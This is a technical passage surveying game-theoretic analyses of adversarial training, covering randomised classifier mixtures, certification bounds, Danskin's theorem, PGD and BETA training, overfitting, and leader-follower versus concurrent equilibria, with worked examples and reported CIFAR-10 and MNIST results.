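$$v(A \cup B) + v(A \cap B) \le v(A) + v(B)$$

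Huber and Strassen had used inequalities of this kind to find a worst-case pair of distributions for robust statistical tests. In this game, that pair is the attacker's equilibrium strategy.

Pydi and Jog attribute the difference between their result and Pinot and colleagues' to the attacker's cost. Their result differs from Meunier and colleagues' example because the example doesn't let the learner choose the classifier that always outputs "minus".

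With two classes and a free choice of classifier, randomising does not help the learner. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability that a mixture answers "plus" on input *x*. Each threshold *t* between 0 and 1 defines a single classifier that answers "plus" wherever *g*(*x*) is above *t*. If the highest value of *g* that the attacker can reach from a minus input is 0.7, the mixture's worst-case error on that input is 70%. The attacker can also fool exactly those threshold classifiers with *t* below 0.7, which are 70% of them. The same reasoning works for plus inputs, using the lowest reachable value. The mixture's worst-case error is therefore the average of the threshold classifiers' worst-case errors, so at least one of them does no worse than the mixture. In the example, thresholds below ½ give an error rate of 100% and the rest give 50%, which averages to the mixture's 75%.

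Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, describe where to look for a deterministic classifier to replace a randomised one, both for mixtures of classifiers and for models that add random noise to their inputs or parameters. The replacement may lie outside the learner's original set of models. For two networks with equal weight, one threshold classifier outputs "plus" if either network does, and the other only if both do. Both classifiers require the learner to run both networks on each input, while a random draw requires running only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give limited computing power as a reason for the interest in random draws.

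With three classes, randomising can help even a learner who may choose any classifier. In one example, an input of each class sits at each corner of a triangle with sides of length 2, and the attacker can move inputs by up to 1. The attacker can move the inputs at any two corners to the midpoint between them, but the third input can't reach it. A single classifier must give one answer at each midpoint, so it can protect at most one corner, and its worst-case error rate is two thirds. A classifier that tosses a coin at each midpoint to choose between the two possible classes has a worst-case error rate of one half. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) say the earlier analysis of two classes gives only limited insight into problems with several classes, which they study using graph theory in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

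### Surrogate losses

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) reports that Frank and Niles-Weed proved a similar minimax theorem for surrogate losses with two classes. Here the learner chooses a function that scores every input. According to *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022), they first found an optimal function that reaches its highest and lowest scores within the attacker's limit around every input, then used it to show that the min-max and max-min values are equal.

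A learner can nearly reach the surrogate game's value and still have a high error rate under attack. In the example on the line, suppose a function gives a score of 0.01 to inputs more than ½ away from 0 and −0.01 to the rest, where a positive score means "plus". Its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, close to the lowest possible value of 0.693. Yet the attacker can make it wrong on every input, while the best classifier is wrong on only half. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* relates this problem to whether the best classifier is essentially unique. The best classifier isn't essentially unique in this example, because always answering "plus" is as good as always answering "minus".

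### Networks of a fixed size

In practice, a learner chooses the parameters of a network with a given width and depth. Gao and colleagues proved that if every parameter stays between two fixed limits, the leader-follower game in this setting has an equilibrium without randomising.

The worst-case loss varies continuously with the parameters. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum, so some network has the lowest possible worst-case loss. That network and the attacker's best response to it form the equilibrium. The proof doesn't show how low this loss is or whether training will find the network.

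For a finite set of training images, Gao and colleagues prove that an equilibrium also exists when the attacker leads. The concurrent game has a mixed equilibrium by Glicksberg's theorem, which extends Nash's result to continuous payoffs on compact sets. They list the values of the three games in the wrong order in their introduction, but the proposition they prove agrees with the standard inequality.

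They also claim that the equilibrium network has the highest possible adversarial accuracy against the best attack if the payoff is the *margin loss*, which is minus the margin. The first half of their argument is sound because a change that makes the margin as small as possible is also a best attack on the count of errors, which is the reason behind Robey and colleagues' proposal. But they then assume that the best network for one payoff is also the best for the other. Suppose one network has worst-case margin losses of −10 and +1 on two images, and another has −1 on both. The first has the lower average, −4.5 compared with −1, but the attacker can fool it on the second image, so its adversarial accuracy is 50% rather than 100%. Some network does have the highest adversarial accuracy on a finite set of *N* images, because the number of correct answers can take only *N* + 1 values, but minimising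 the average margin loss may not find it.

When the payoff counts errors, many networks can be equally good for the learner. If no image is exactly on the border between success and failure, a small enough change to the parameters does not change the number of errors under attack. Gao and colleagues relied on this when they retrained a small CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images, letting its parameters change by at most 3%. Its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 72.16% to 75.41%, while its adversarial accuracy stayed at about 40.1%.

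### Does randomising help in practice?

Pinot and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network adversarially and a second on images altered to fool the first. They then used the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The attacker knew these probabilities and attacked the exact average over the two networks, using 100 steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255. Under this attack, the mixture had 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered images, it had 80% accuracy, compared with 83% for the single network.

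*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) argues that gains like these give a false sense of security, because attacks based on PGD are poorly suited to mixtures, and presents an attack that avoids their weaknesses. One reason an attack on the average loss can fail is that cross-entropy is steepest where a model is already wrong. The gradient may therefore keep raising the loss of a network that the attacker has already fooled, instead of leading to a change that also fools the other.

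Finding the best attack on a mixture is hard even for simple models. The best attack on a single linear classifier just moves each input value in the direction that lowers the margin, but the best attack on a mixture of linear classifiers has to fool as many of them as possible with the same change. Meunier and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a dataset, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. A failed attack on a mixture is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on one of its members.

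Meunier and colleagues trained whole mixtures against attacks on the averaged loss and got a smaller improvement, a little over one percentage point above a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four, and they said the experiments took too much computation for them to draw precise conclusions. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge that earlier mixtures were more vulnerable than first claimed, and ask when mixtures help, what their limits are and how to train them.

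Randomising may stop helping the learner if the attacker can try again. Suppose a mixture draws a new model for every query and an altered image fools it half the time. An attacker who submits that image five times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Randomising is more useful when a failed attempt leads to a penalty, such as a blocked account.

Some users also need the same input to get the same answer every time. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to make a classifier that adds random noise to its input deterministic by fixing enough random draws in advance. With high probability, the new classifier's loss under attack is close to the original's.

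### How to certify a mixture

With a randomised classifier, the same altered image may succeed on one draw and fail on the next, as *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out. A verifier therefore has to bound a probability of failure. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of drawing model *i*, and let *e*ᵢ be 1 if that model gets the altered input wrong and 0 otherwise. Against an attacker who cannot see the draw, the quantity to bound is on the left:

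$$\max_{\delta\in S}\sum_i p_i\, e_i(x+\delta) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\, \max_{\delta\in S} e_i(x+\delta)$$

The left side is the largest average error the attacker can cause by using the same change against all the models. On the right side, the attacker chooses the worst change for each model separately, and the resulting errors are averaged. For a minus input in the example on the line, the left side is one half and the right side is one.

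A verifier that checks each model separately can bound only the right side. That bound is valid, and it is the correct figure for an attacker who sees which model was drawn, but it doesn't show any benefit from randomising. To bound the left side, the verifier has to check several models together to find which of them the same change can fool.

Suppose a mixture has three models with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and for each model the attacker can find a permitted change to the input that fools it. Checking the models one at a time shows only that the failure probability is at most 1. If the verifier proves for each of the three pairs that no permitted change fools both models, then any change fools at most one model, so the failure probability is at most 0.4. With more models, the number of groups to check can grow exponentially.

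A bound below one half also certifies a deterministic classifier. If models with more than half of the total probability give the correct answer under every permitted change, a weighted vote among all the models is always correct. The vote requires running every model, but the attacker gains nothing from repeated attempts. Randomised smoothing applies the same idea to an infinite mixture of copies of one network, each with different random noise added to its input.

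## Which game does adversarial training play in practice?

Adversarial training approximates the leader-follower game in which the learner leads. Gao and colleagues prove that the learner's equilibrium strategy in that game is a network with the lowest possible worst-case loss, which is what Mądry and colleagues set out to find. How closely training approximates this game depends largely on how good the attack in the training loop is.

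### The training loop

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues repeat four steps.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their correct classes.
2. For each image, start from a random point in the perturbation set and run seven steps of PGD, each changing colour values by 2 out of 255, within the limit of 8. The parameters stay fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the altered images with respect to the parameters. The altered images stay fixed.
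4. Move the parameters a small step against this gradient and go back to step 1.

They run PGD only once per image in each batch, because each image gets a new random start on later passes through the data.

Step 2 is the follower's move, since the attack uses the current parameters. Step 3 looks less like a leader's move, because the learner holds the altered images fixed, as if the attacker would not react to the new parameters. A leader should anticipate that reaction.

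This is one reason papers disagree about which game describes the training loop. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, describe it as a game in which the players have equal standing and neither knows the other's strategy. Balcan and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat it as alternating best responses, which may never converge even for a linear classifier.

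The size of the learner's step matters. A learner who trained to completion on one set of altered images before the attacker moved again would be giving a best response, and could cycle as in the example with edges and colours. In the actual loop, the parameters change only slightly before the attack starts again, so the loop amounts to gradient descent on the worst-case loss, provided that the gradient in step 3 gives a descent direction for that loss.

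### Why the learner can ignore the attacker's reaction

For a single image, let *g*(θ, δ) be the loss when the model with parameters θ meets the change δ, and let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any permitted change produces. If δ\*(θ) is the attacker's best response, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\varphi}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}$$

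The first term is the direct effect of the parameters on the loss, with the altered image held fixed. The second is the effect of the attacker's reaction. Step 3 computes only the direct effect.

Leaving out the reaction is harmless if the attacker is already at the best response. If the best response is in the interior of the perturbation set, ∂*g*/∂δ is zero there, because otherwise the attacker could raise the loss by changing δ slightly. The second term is then zero.

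For example, let *g* = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −2 and 2. At θ = 1, the best response is δ = 1 and the loss is 0.5. If θ rises to 1.01 and δ stays at 1, the loss is 0.51. If the attacker switches to the new best response, δ = 1.01, the loss is 0.51005. The direct effect is 0.01 and the reaction adds only 0.00005. Halving the learner's step would halve the direct effect but quarter the amount the reaction adds.

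*Danskin's theorem* extends this to best responses at the edge of the set and to cases with several best responses. It has three conditions:

- The perturbation set is non-empty and compact, as an ℓ∞ ball is.
- For every permitted change, the loss is differentiable in the parameters.
- The gradient with respect to the parameters varies continuously with the parameters and the change together.

The worst-case loss then has a slope in every direction *h*, given by

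$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\,\in\,\Delta^*(\theta)} h^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta)$$

where Δ\*(θ) is the set of all best responses. If there is only one, δ\*, the worst-case loss is differentiable and its gradient is simply ∇*g*(θ, δ\*) with respect to θ, which is what step 3 computes. The theorem does not require the loss to have a single peak in δ, but it does require the attacker to find the highest one.

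Image classifiers don't fully meet these conditions. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues reply that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. PGD may also stop at a local peak. They argue that the theorem then still applies to a smaller perturbation set in which that peak is the highest point. This is correct, but a step that lowers the worst loss in the smaller set may leave a more damaging perturbation elsewhere in the original set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still needs at least one truly optimal attack. With a suboptimal attack, the computed gradient can be zero and training can stall.

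The main support for the method is therefore experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on altered training images fell steadily. In their tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fast gradient sign method reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. An adversarially trained network was still 89.3% accurate under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

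Network size also mattered. Small networks that could learn to classify unaltered digits gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. If a network is too small to represent a robust classifier, a better optimiser will not help.

Mądry and colleagues also found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters. Each rescaled the image and set values below a threshold to zero, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. They then built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD made it misclassify every test image.

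### When several attacks tie

Mądry and colleagues wrongly concluded from Danskin's theorem that a nonzero gradient at any single best attack gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the worst-case loss rises no matter how small a step the learner takes.

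The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises when the parameters move along the gradient. A smooth function would then fall in the opposite direction, but a maximum over several attacks may not, because a different attack can become the strongest.

Suppose a model has two parameters, *u* and *v*, both currently zero, and two attacks on an image tie as the most damaging. Attack A produces a loss of 1 + 2*u* + *v* and attack B a loss of 1 − *u* + *v*. The attacker finds A, whose gradient is (2, 1). The learner steps against this gradient with a step size of 0.1, which moves *u* to −0.2 and *v* to −0.1. The loss under A falls to 0.5, but the loss under B rises to 1.1. The worst-case loss has therefore risen from 1 to 1.1, and a smaller step would also raise it.

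The remedy that Latorre and colleagues propose, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), combines the gradients of several best attacks. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) sets out the calculation. Given *M* best attacks, the learner looks for weights α that are non-negative, add up to 1, and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta_m)\Big\|^2$$

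The learner then moves against the combined gradient. In the example, the weights are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, and the combined gradient is (0, 1). Lowering *v* by 0.1 reduces both losses to 0.9.

Minimising the worst-case loss tends to create ties between attacks, because lowering the highest loss reduces the worst case only until another attack's loss matches it. Near-ties cause the same problem when steps are of ordinary size. If the loss under B had started at 0.95, the step above would still have raised the worst-case loss from 1 to 1.05.

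Latorre and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, DDi gains robustness faster than PGD training early in training for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a common operation that rescales the values inside a network). PGD training still does better for the usual networks, which have ReLU units and batch normalisation, and the researchers say that current theory cannot explain why. The correction therefore removes the proof that the standard loop always makes progress, but it has not produced a better way to train the networks people use.

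### What happens when the attack is weak

The altered image in step 2 comes from a particular procedure, *A*. Whatever the procedure, the loss it reaches cannot exceed the true worst case:

$$L(\theta,\, x + A(\theta, x, y),\, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The learner can directly measure and lower only the left side, the loss that the attack finds. This loss can fall in two ways, and nothing in the training loop distinguishes between them. The true worst-case loss on the right side may fall as well, which makes the model more robust, or the gap between the two sides may widen because the attack has become worse at finding high-loss inputs for this model.

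The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single full-sized step, leaves a lot of room for the gap to grow. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and measured its accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Unaltered images | Single-step attack | Seven-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 |
| Against the single-step attack | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
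| Against seven-step PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 |

The network trained against single steps did worse under PGD than the network with no adversarial training. It also classified images altered by the single-step attack better than unaltered ones. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, in which the attack uses the correct class to compute its change and produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognise them.

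A network can resist a single-step attack but not a multi-step one. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.1 at the original image, rises to 3 halfway to the perturbation limit, and falls back to 0.1 at the limit. The gradient at the original image points toward the peak, but a full-sized step goes past it. PGD takes steps a quarter as long and stops near the peak.

The collapse is known as *catastrophic overfitting*. Robey and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, against the single-step attack and compared the checkpoint that did best on held-out data with the last one. Between the two, accuracy fell from 42.64% to 1.49% under ten-step PGD, and from 41.56% to zero under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Accuracy under the single-step attack hardly changed, going from 94.26% to 94.22%, so monitoring training with that attack alone would not have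 revealed the collapse.

A single gradient step can be enough when the perturbation set is small. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss is then often nearly linear across the whole set, so one step ends near the point that PGD reaches.

Adversarial training can also make text classifiers harder to attack without making them robust. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* shows that it can make a language classifier's probabilities so unreliable that common attacks lose the signal that guides their search. The classifier then appears up to three times as robust as it is. An attacker can recover the signal by dividing all the model's scores by a suitable constant before converting them to probabilities, which leaves the model's answers unchanged.

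*Robust overfitting* is a separate problem that also affects training against stronger attacks. The model keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse on new ones. When Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against ten-step PGD, its accuracy on attacked test images peaked soon after epoch 100, when they first reduced the step size, and then declined. Between the best and the last checkpoint, accuracy under attack dropped from 46.74% to 39.90%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only half a point.

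### Putting the attacker's reaction back in

Running more PGD steps can strengthen a weak attack, but each extra step requires another pass through the network for every image. Other methods keep the attack short and change the learner's gradient to account for how the attack will respond.

Zuo and colleagues do this by *unrolling* the attack. They treat each of its *K* steps as a function of the parameters and differentiate through the whole sequence. In the earlier example, *g* = θδ − δ²/2, suppose the attacker starts at δ = 0 and takes one step of 0.5 times the slope, ending at δ = 0.5θ. At θ = 1, a learner who holds δ fixed computes a slope of 0.5. The loss that this attacker actually achieves is 0.375θ², whose slope is 0.75. The missing 0.25 is the reaction term, which is no longer zero because the attacker stopped short of the peak. (With a full best response, the slope would be 1.)

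This helps settle the disagreement about which game the standard loop plays. When the attack is a unique best response and the theorem's other conditions hold, the reaction term vanishes, so the standard gradient is already the leader's gradient. Zuo and colleagues' criticism applies when the attack is short, as in their own method, which uses one or two steps.

SALT is a training method for language models, designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text. The attacker perturbs the numerical representations of words, and the learner is penalized when its output changes. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the language model BERT-base averaged 81.5 with ordinary fine-tuning, 83.8 with SMART, an earlier method whose penalty does not account for the attacker's reaction, and 84.5 with SALT. The only test of robustness used ANLI, a collection of questions that people wrote to fool a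 model. Accuracy on its development set was 46.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 47.8% with SMART and 49.3% with SALT. These results suggest that accounting for the attacker's reaction helps, but they are weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who searches with gradients.

If the follower reaches a best response, the leader can compute the reaction without retracing the attacker's steps. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, start from the fact that the follower's slope is zero at an interior best response and must stay zero as the leader moves. If *f* is the follower's cost, this gives

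$$\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \delta^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \delta\, \partial \theta}$$

The formula requires the matrix of second derivatives to be invertible. In a zero-sum game, the learner multiplies this reaction by a slope of zero, which gives Danskin's result again. The reaction matters when the players have different payoffs.

They prove that in zero-sum games, the only stable resting points of this procedure are local leader-follower equilibria. Their neural-network experiments used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, and did not test robust classifiers. The formula has a further difficulty with image attacks, because the best change often pushes many colour values to their limits, where the follower's slope need not be zero.

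Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed a two-level formulation for image classifiers. According to Robey and colleagues, it replaces the attacker's objective with a linear approximation, and it was mainly meant to justify Fast AT, a low-compute form of adversarial training, and is limited to that method.

Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, give up the ideal follower altogether. Finding the best attack is NP-hard in general, so they assume that the attacker has a fixed list of algorithms *A*₁, …, *A*ₖ, runs all of them, and keeps the most damaging result. The learner solves

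$$\min_\theta\, \max_{i}\; g(\theta, A_i(\theta))$$

and differentiates through the algorithms. If each algorithm is *smooth*, meaning roughly that its output and the slope of its output change gradually with the parameters, gradient descent cannot cycle. It gets within ε of a stationary point, where no small step improves the loss to first order, after a number of gradient computations proportional to 1/ε⁴. That point need not be the best model overall.

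PGD's projection step makes it non-smooth in this sense, so for their MNIST experiment they used ten steps of plain gradient ascent with no limit on the change to the input. Networks trained with the full derivative were more robust than those trained in the standard way, including against attacks with other step sizes and numbers of steps, but each update took about twice as much computation. They present this as a proof of concept on simple problems.

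The guarantee has a limited meaning for security. It concerns the loss under the listed algorithms, which is the left side of the inequality above. A learner whose list contained only the single-step attack could do extremely well at that game and still have no robustness to PGD, as the wide CIFAR-10 network did. (The single-step attack is not smooth either, so the convergence theorem would not cover it.)

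### Should the attacker and the learner have different payoffs?

Robey and colleagues trace the weakness to the attacker's objective. In the earlier example with ten classes, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks a harmless change with a loss of 2.21 over one that causes an error with a loss of 0.71. The problem grows with the number of classes: with 1,000, the loss can be about 6.8 when a network gives all classes nearly equal probability but still picks the right one, while it stays near 0.7 when the network narrowly picks the wrong one of two likely classes.

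They conclude that the players should optimise different quantities. The learner should keep minimising cross-entropy, while the attacker should maximise the *negative margin*, which is the margin with its sign reversed. With *z*ⱼ for the score of class *j*, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\right] \quad\text{where}\quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\, \max_{j\neq y}\, \left[z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\right]$$

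This game is not zero-sum, since a change that gives the attacker the highest payoff may not give the learner the highest loss.

Their claim that the usual approach "voids all guarantees" on robustness goes too far. If the attacker could find the true maximum of the cross-entropy, it would still be an upper bound on the worst-case error, though a looser one. In the example, with base-2 logarithms, the true error is 1, the bound from the margin attack is 1.03 and the bound from the cross-entropy attack is 3.18. When the search is imperfect, neither attack gives a bound. Their argument about what the learner trains on is stronger. In the same example, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the image that the model already classifies correctly, and the learner uses its update on that image.

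Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), works as follows.

1. For each wrong class, start a separate change to the image.
2. Move each change in the direction that raises the score of its class relative to the correct one, and project it back into the perturbation set. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
3. Keep the change with the largest negative margin.

Splitting the problem by class avoids the kinks that arise when the leading wrong class changes during the search, but it requires nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and would require 999 on ImageNet. In BETA adversarial training, the learner then takes an ordinary gradient step on the cross-entropy of the chosen image.

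That gradient step raises a theoretical difficulty. Danskin's theorem allows the learner to ignore the attacker's reaction when both players care about the same function. Here they don't, so the reaction can affect the learner's loss even if the attacker searches perfectly, and BETA training leaves it out. (With two classes the difficulty disappears, because cross-entropy rises whenever the margin falls and both attackers would choose the same image.)

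Robey and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, using five attacks: the single-step attack, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, ten-step BETA, and APGD. Each attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the table shows the lowest of the five accuracies, in per cent. TRADES and MART are two established variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | Unaltered images, last checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, last checkpoint |
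|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 75.43 | 40.30 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.21 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.42 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| MART, 10 steps | 77.20 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.30 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 81.72 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

The clearest gain is at the last checkpoint, where training with BETA shows almost no robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues take this as a sign that the wrong objective causes robust overfitting. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since it comes from one kind of network on one dataset.

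BETA did little to improve peak robustness. At the best checkpoint, robust accuracy was 44.32% with ten-step BETA, 43.64% with PGD and 44.81% with MART. Twenty-step BETA reached 45.27%, about half a point more than MART, but it uses twice as many steps and repeats them for every wrong class. Ten-step BETA was more accurate on unaltered images than PGD, TRADES or MART.

BETA came close to AutoAttack when used to test finished models. On nine highly robust models, its estimates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher, although it ran 30 steps from a single start while AutoAttack ran four attacks of 100 steps with five restarts. But APGD-T, an existing attack that also aims at particular wrong classes, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps. So for evaluation, the theory mostly explains why targeted attacks already worked well.

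### Where adversarial accuracy stands

Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen substantially since Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% under PGD in 2017. Among the models Robey and colleagues used to compare attacks, the best from 2021 had 66.58% under the stronger AutoAttack and the best from 2023 had 70.69%. The highest adversarial accuracy in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is 75.28%, so even that model misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack.

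Making a model robust also still lowers its ordinary accuracy, by about six percentage points in Bunzel's comparison. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still treat this trade-off as a central problem of adversarial training. They found that making the training attack stronger or weaker for images near the boundary between classes barely affects a model's robustness. If so, adversarial training may sacrifice some accuracy without making the model more robust.

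## Why are concurrent games hard to solve, and is the leader-follower game easier?

In the standard training loop, the attacker responds to a model that the learner has already fixed. In a concurrent game, neither player can wait for the other, so each tries to improve its choice while its opponent is also changing. Their choices can then cycle without reaching a solution, even when the solution is obvious.

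### Circling the solution

Suppose the learner picks a number *x* and the attacker picks a number *y*, both between −1 and 1, and the payoff is *xy*. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. If *x* is zero, the attacker cannot change the payoff, and if *y* is zero, neither can the learner.

Now let both players take gradient steps of size 0.1. The payoff has slope *y* in the direction of *x*, and slope *x* in the direction of *y*. The learner steps down and the attacker steps up:

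$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,x_t$$

When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = 1.01\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

Away from the boundary, each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, or about 1.005. If play starts at *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0, it circles the solution once every 63 steps, and the distance doubles in 140 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but cannot reverse it, because a step size of η multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), which is always above 1. Taking turns doesn't solve the problem either. If the attacker takes its small step after seeing the learner's new *x*, the quantity *x*² + *y*² − 0.1*xy* stays constant, so play keeps following an ellipse around the solution.

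A leader who foresees the answer has no such trouble. The attacker will reply with 1 if *x* is positive and with −1 if *x* is negative, so the payoff will be |*x*| either way. The leader minimises |*x*| and picks zero. The value of this game is zero whatever the order of play, so the order affects only whether a simple method finds the solution. (Fixed steps of 0.1 on |*x*| end up hopping back and forth across zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1, but steps that shrink over time settle down.)

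Concurrent players can also look ahead a little. In the *extragradient* method, each player computes a trial step, finds the slopes at the trial point, and uses those slopes for the real step from the original position. For the payoff *xy*, this gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,(y_t + 0.1\,x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,(x_t - 0.1\,y_t)$$

The distance now shrinks by a factor of √0.9901, or about 0.995, at every step, and halves in 140 steps.

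### A linear classifier whose weights never settle

Balcan and colleagues found non-convergence in a game much closer to adversarial training. The two classes, labelled +1 and −1, are equally common. The first feature of each input equals the label with probability *p* and is its opposite otherwise. Each of the many other features has a mean of μ times the label, where μ is smaller than the attacker's limit ε. The learner fits a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features. It minimises a penalty on large weights plus the average of max(0, 1 − margin), where the margin is the label times the weighted sum.

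In each round, the attacker gives its best response to the current weights, and the learner then trains to completion on the altered data. In the experiment, a weak feature has mean μ = 0.01 in the plus class, and the attacker can shift it by ε = 0.02. The minus class is the mirror image. If the feature has a positive weight, the attacker lowers it by 0.02 in the plus class, so its mean there falls to −0.01. The feature now points to the wrong class, and the learner gives it a negative weight. The attacker then raises the original feature by 0.02 in the plus class, so its mean there becomes 0.03, and the learner returns to a positive weight.

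Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on such a feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next. The weights never converge if ε is more than twice each μ, the variances are bounded, there are enough weak features, and the penalty on weights is large enough.

Yet the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. The attacker shifts each weak feature by exactly its mean, 0.01, so that its mean becomes zero in both classes, and the learner gives it no weight. The attacker cannot gain by changing the feature further, because a feature with no weight does not affect the loss. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all the features whose relationship to the class the attacker could reverse. The attacker uses only half its permitted strength on those features, because at full strength they would again carry information about the class, and the learner would use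 it.

A learner who leads gets to a robust classifier directly. For a linear classifier, the best attack has a formula, so the learner can put it into the loss. With *w* for the weights and *y* for the label, the worst-case loss on an input *x* is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - y\,w^{\top}x + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|\right)$$

A unit of weight on a weak feature raises the margin by 0.01 on average, but the attack lowers it by 0.02, so the weight reduces the average margin under attack. Balcan and colleagues call this method optimal adversarial training and prove that it also puts no weight on the weak features.

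In a test with 10,000 training examples, 2,000 features and *p* = 0.7, alternating best responses produced a classifier that got every unaltered test example right and every attacked one wrong. The leader's method scored 70% on both, as expected from a classifier that relies on the first feature. The perfect score on unaltered examples is possible because averaging the 2,000 weak features removes most of their noise. Each has a standard deviation of 0.01, but their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.0002 and a mean of 0.01. The attack shifts that average by 0.02, enough to reverse its sign.

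On MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with attacks limited to 64/255, the leader's method reached about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, compared with 20% for the alternating method. The learner took five gradient steps per round. With a single gradient step, the two methods did about equally well. The alternating method's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with a second step, and by almost 20 in total with a third.

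So the failure comes from training too far against one fixed attack, which the standard loop avoids in this experiment by taking a single small step. The theorems also assume that both players find exact best responses and that features are independent once the class is known, which is not true of the pixels in a photograph.

### When the leader's solution is not an equilibrium

In the game with payoff *xy*, the leader's solution is also the equilibrium, but in other games the two can differ. One example is the payoff −*x*² + 4*xy* − *y*², with *x* between −1 and 1 and *y* between −2 and 2. The attacker's best response is *y* = 2*x*, which gives a payoff of 3*x*², so the learner, as leader, picks *x* = 0 and the attacker replies with *y* = 0. This pair is not an equilibrium of the concurrent game, because if the attacker stays at *y* = 0, the payoff is −*x*², and the learner can lower it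 by moving *x* in either direction.

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) studies *local minimax points*, which include pairs like this one. At such a point, the attacker's choice is the best of the nearby replies. The learner's choice is the best of the nearby models, given that the attacker may adjust its reply slightly. At a *local saddle point*, the local version of an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its choice slightly while the other's stays fixed. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) shows that, under mild continuity conditions, local saddle points are a special kind of local minimax point.

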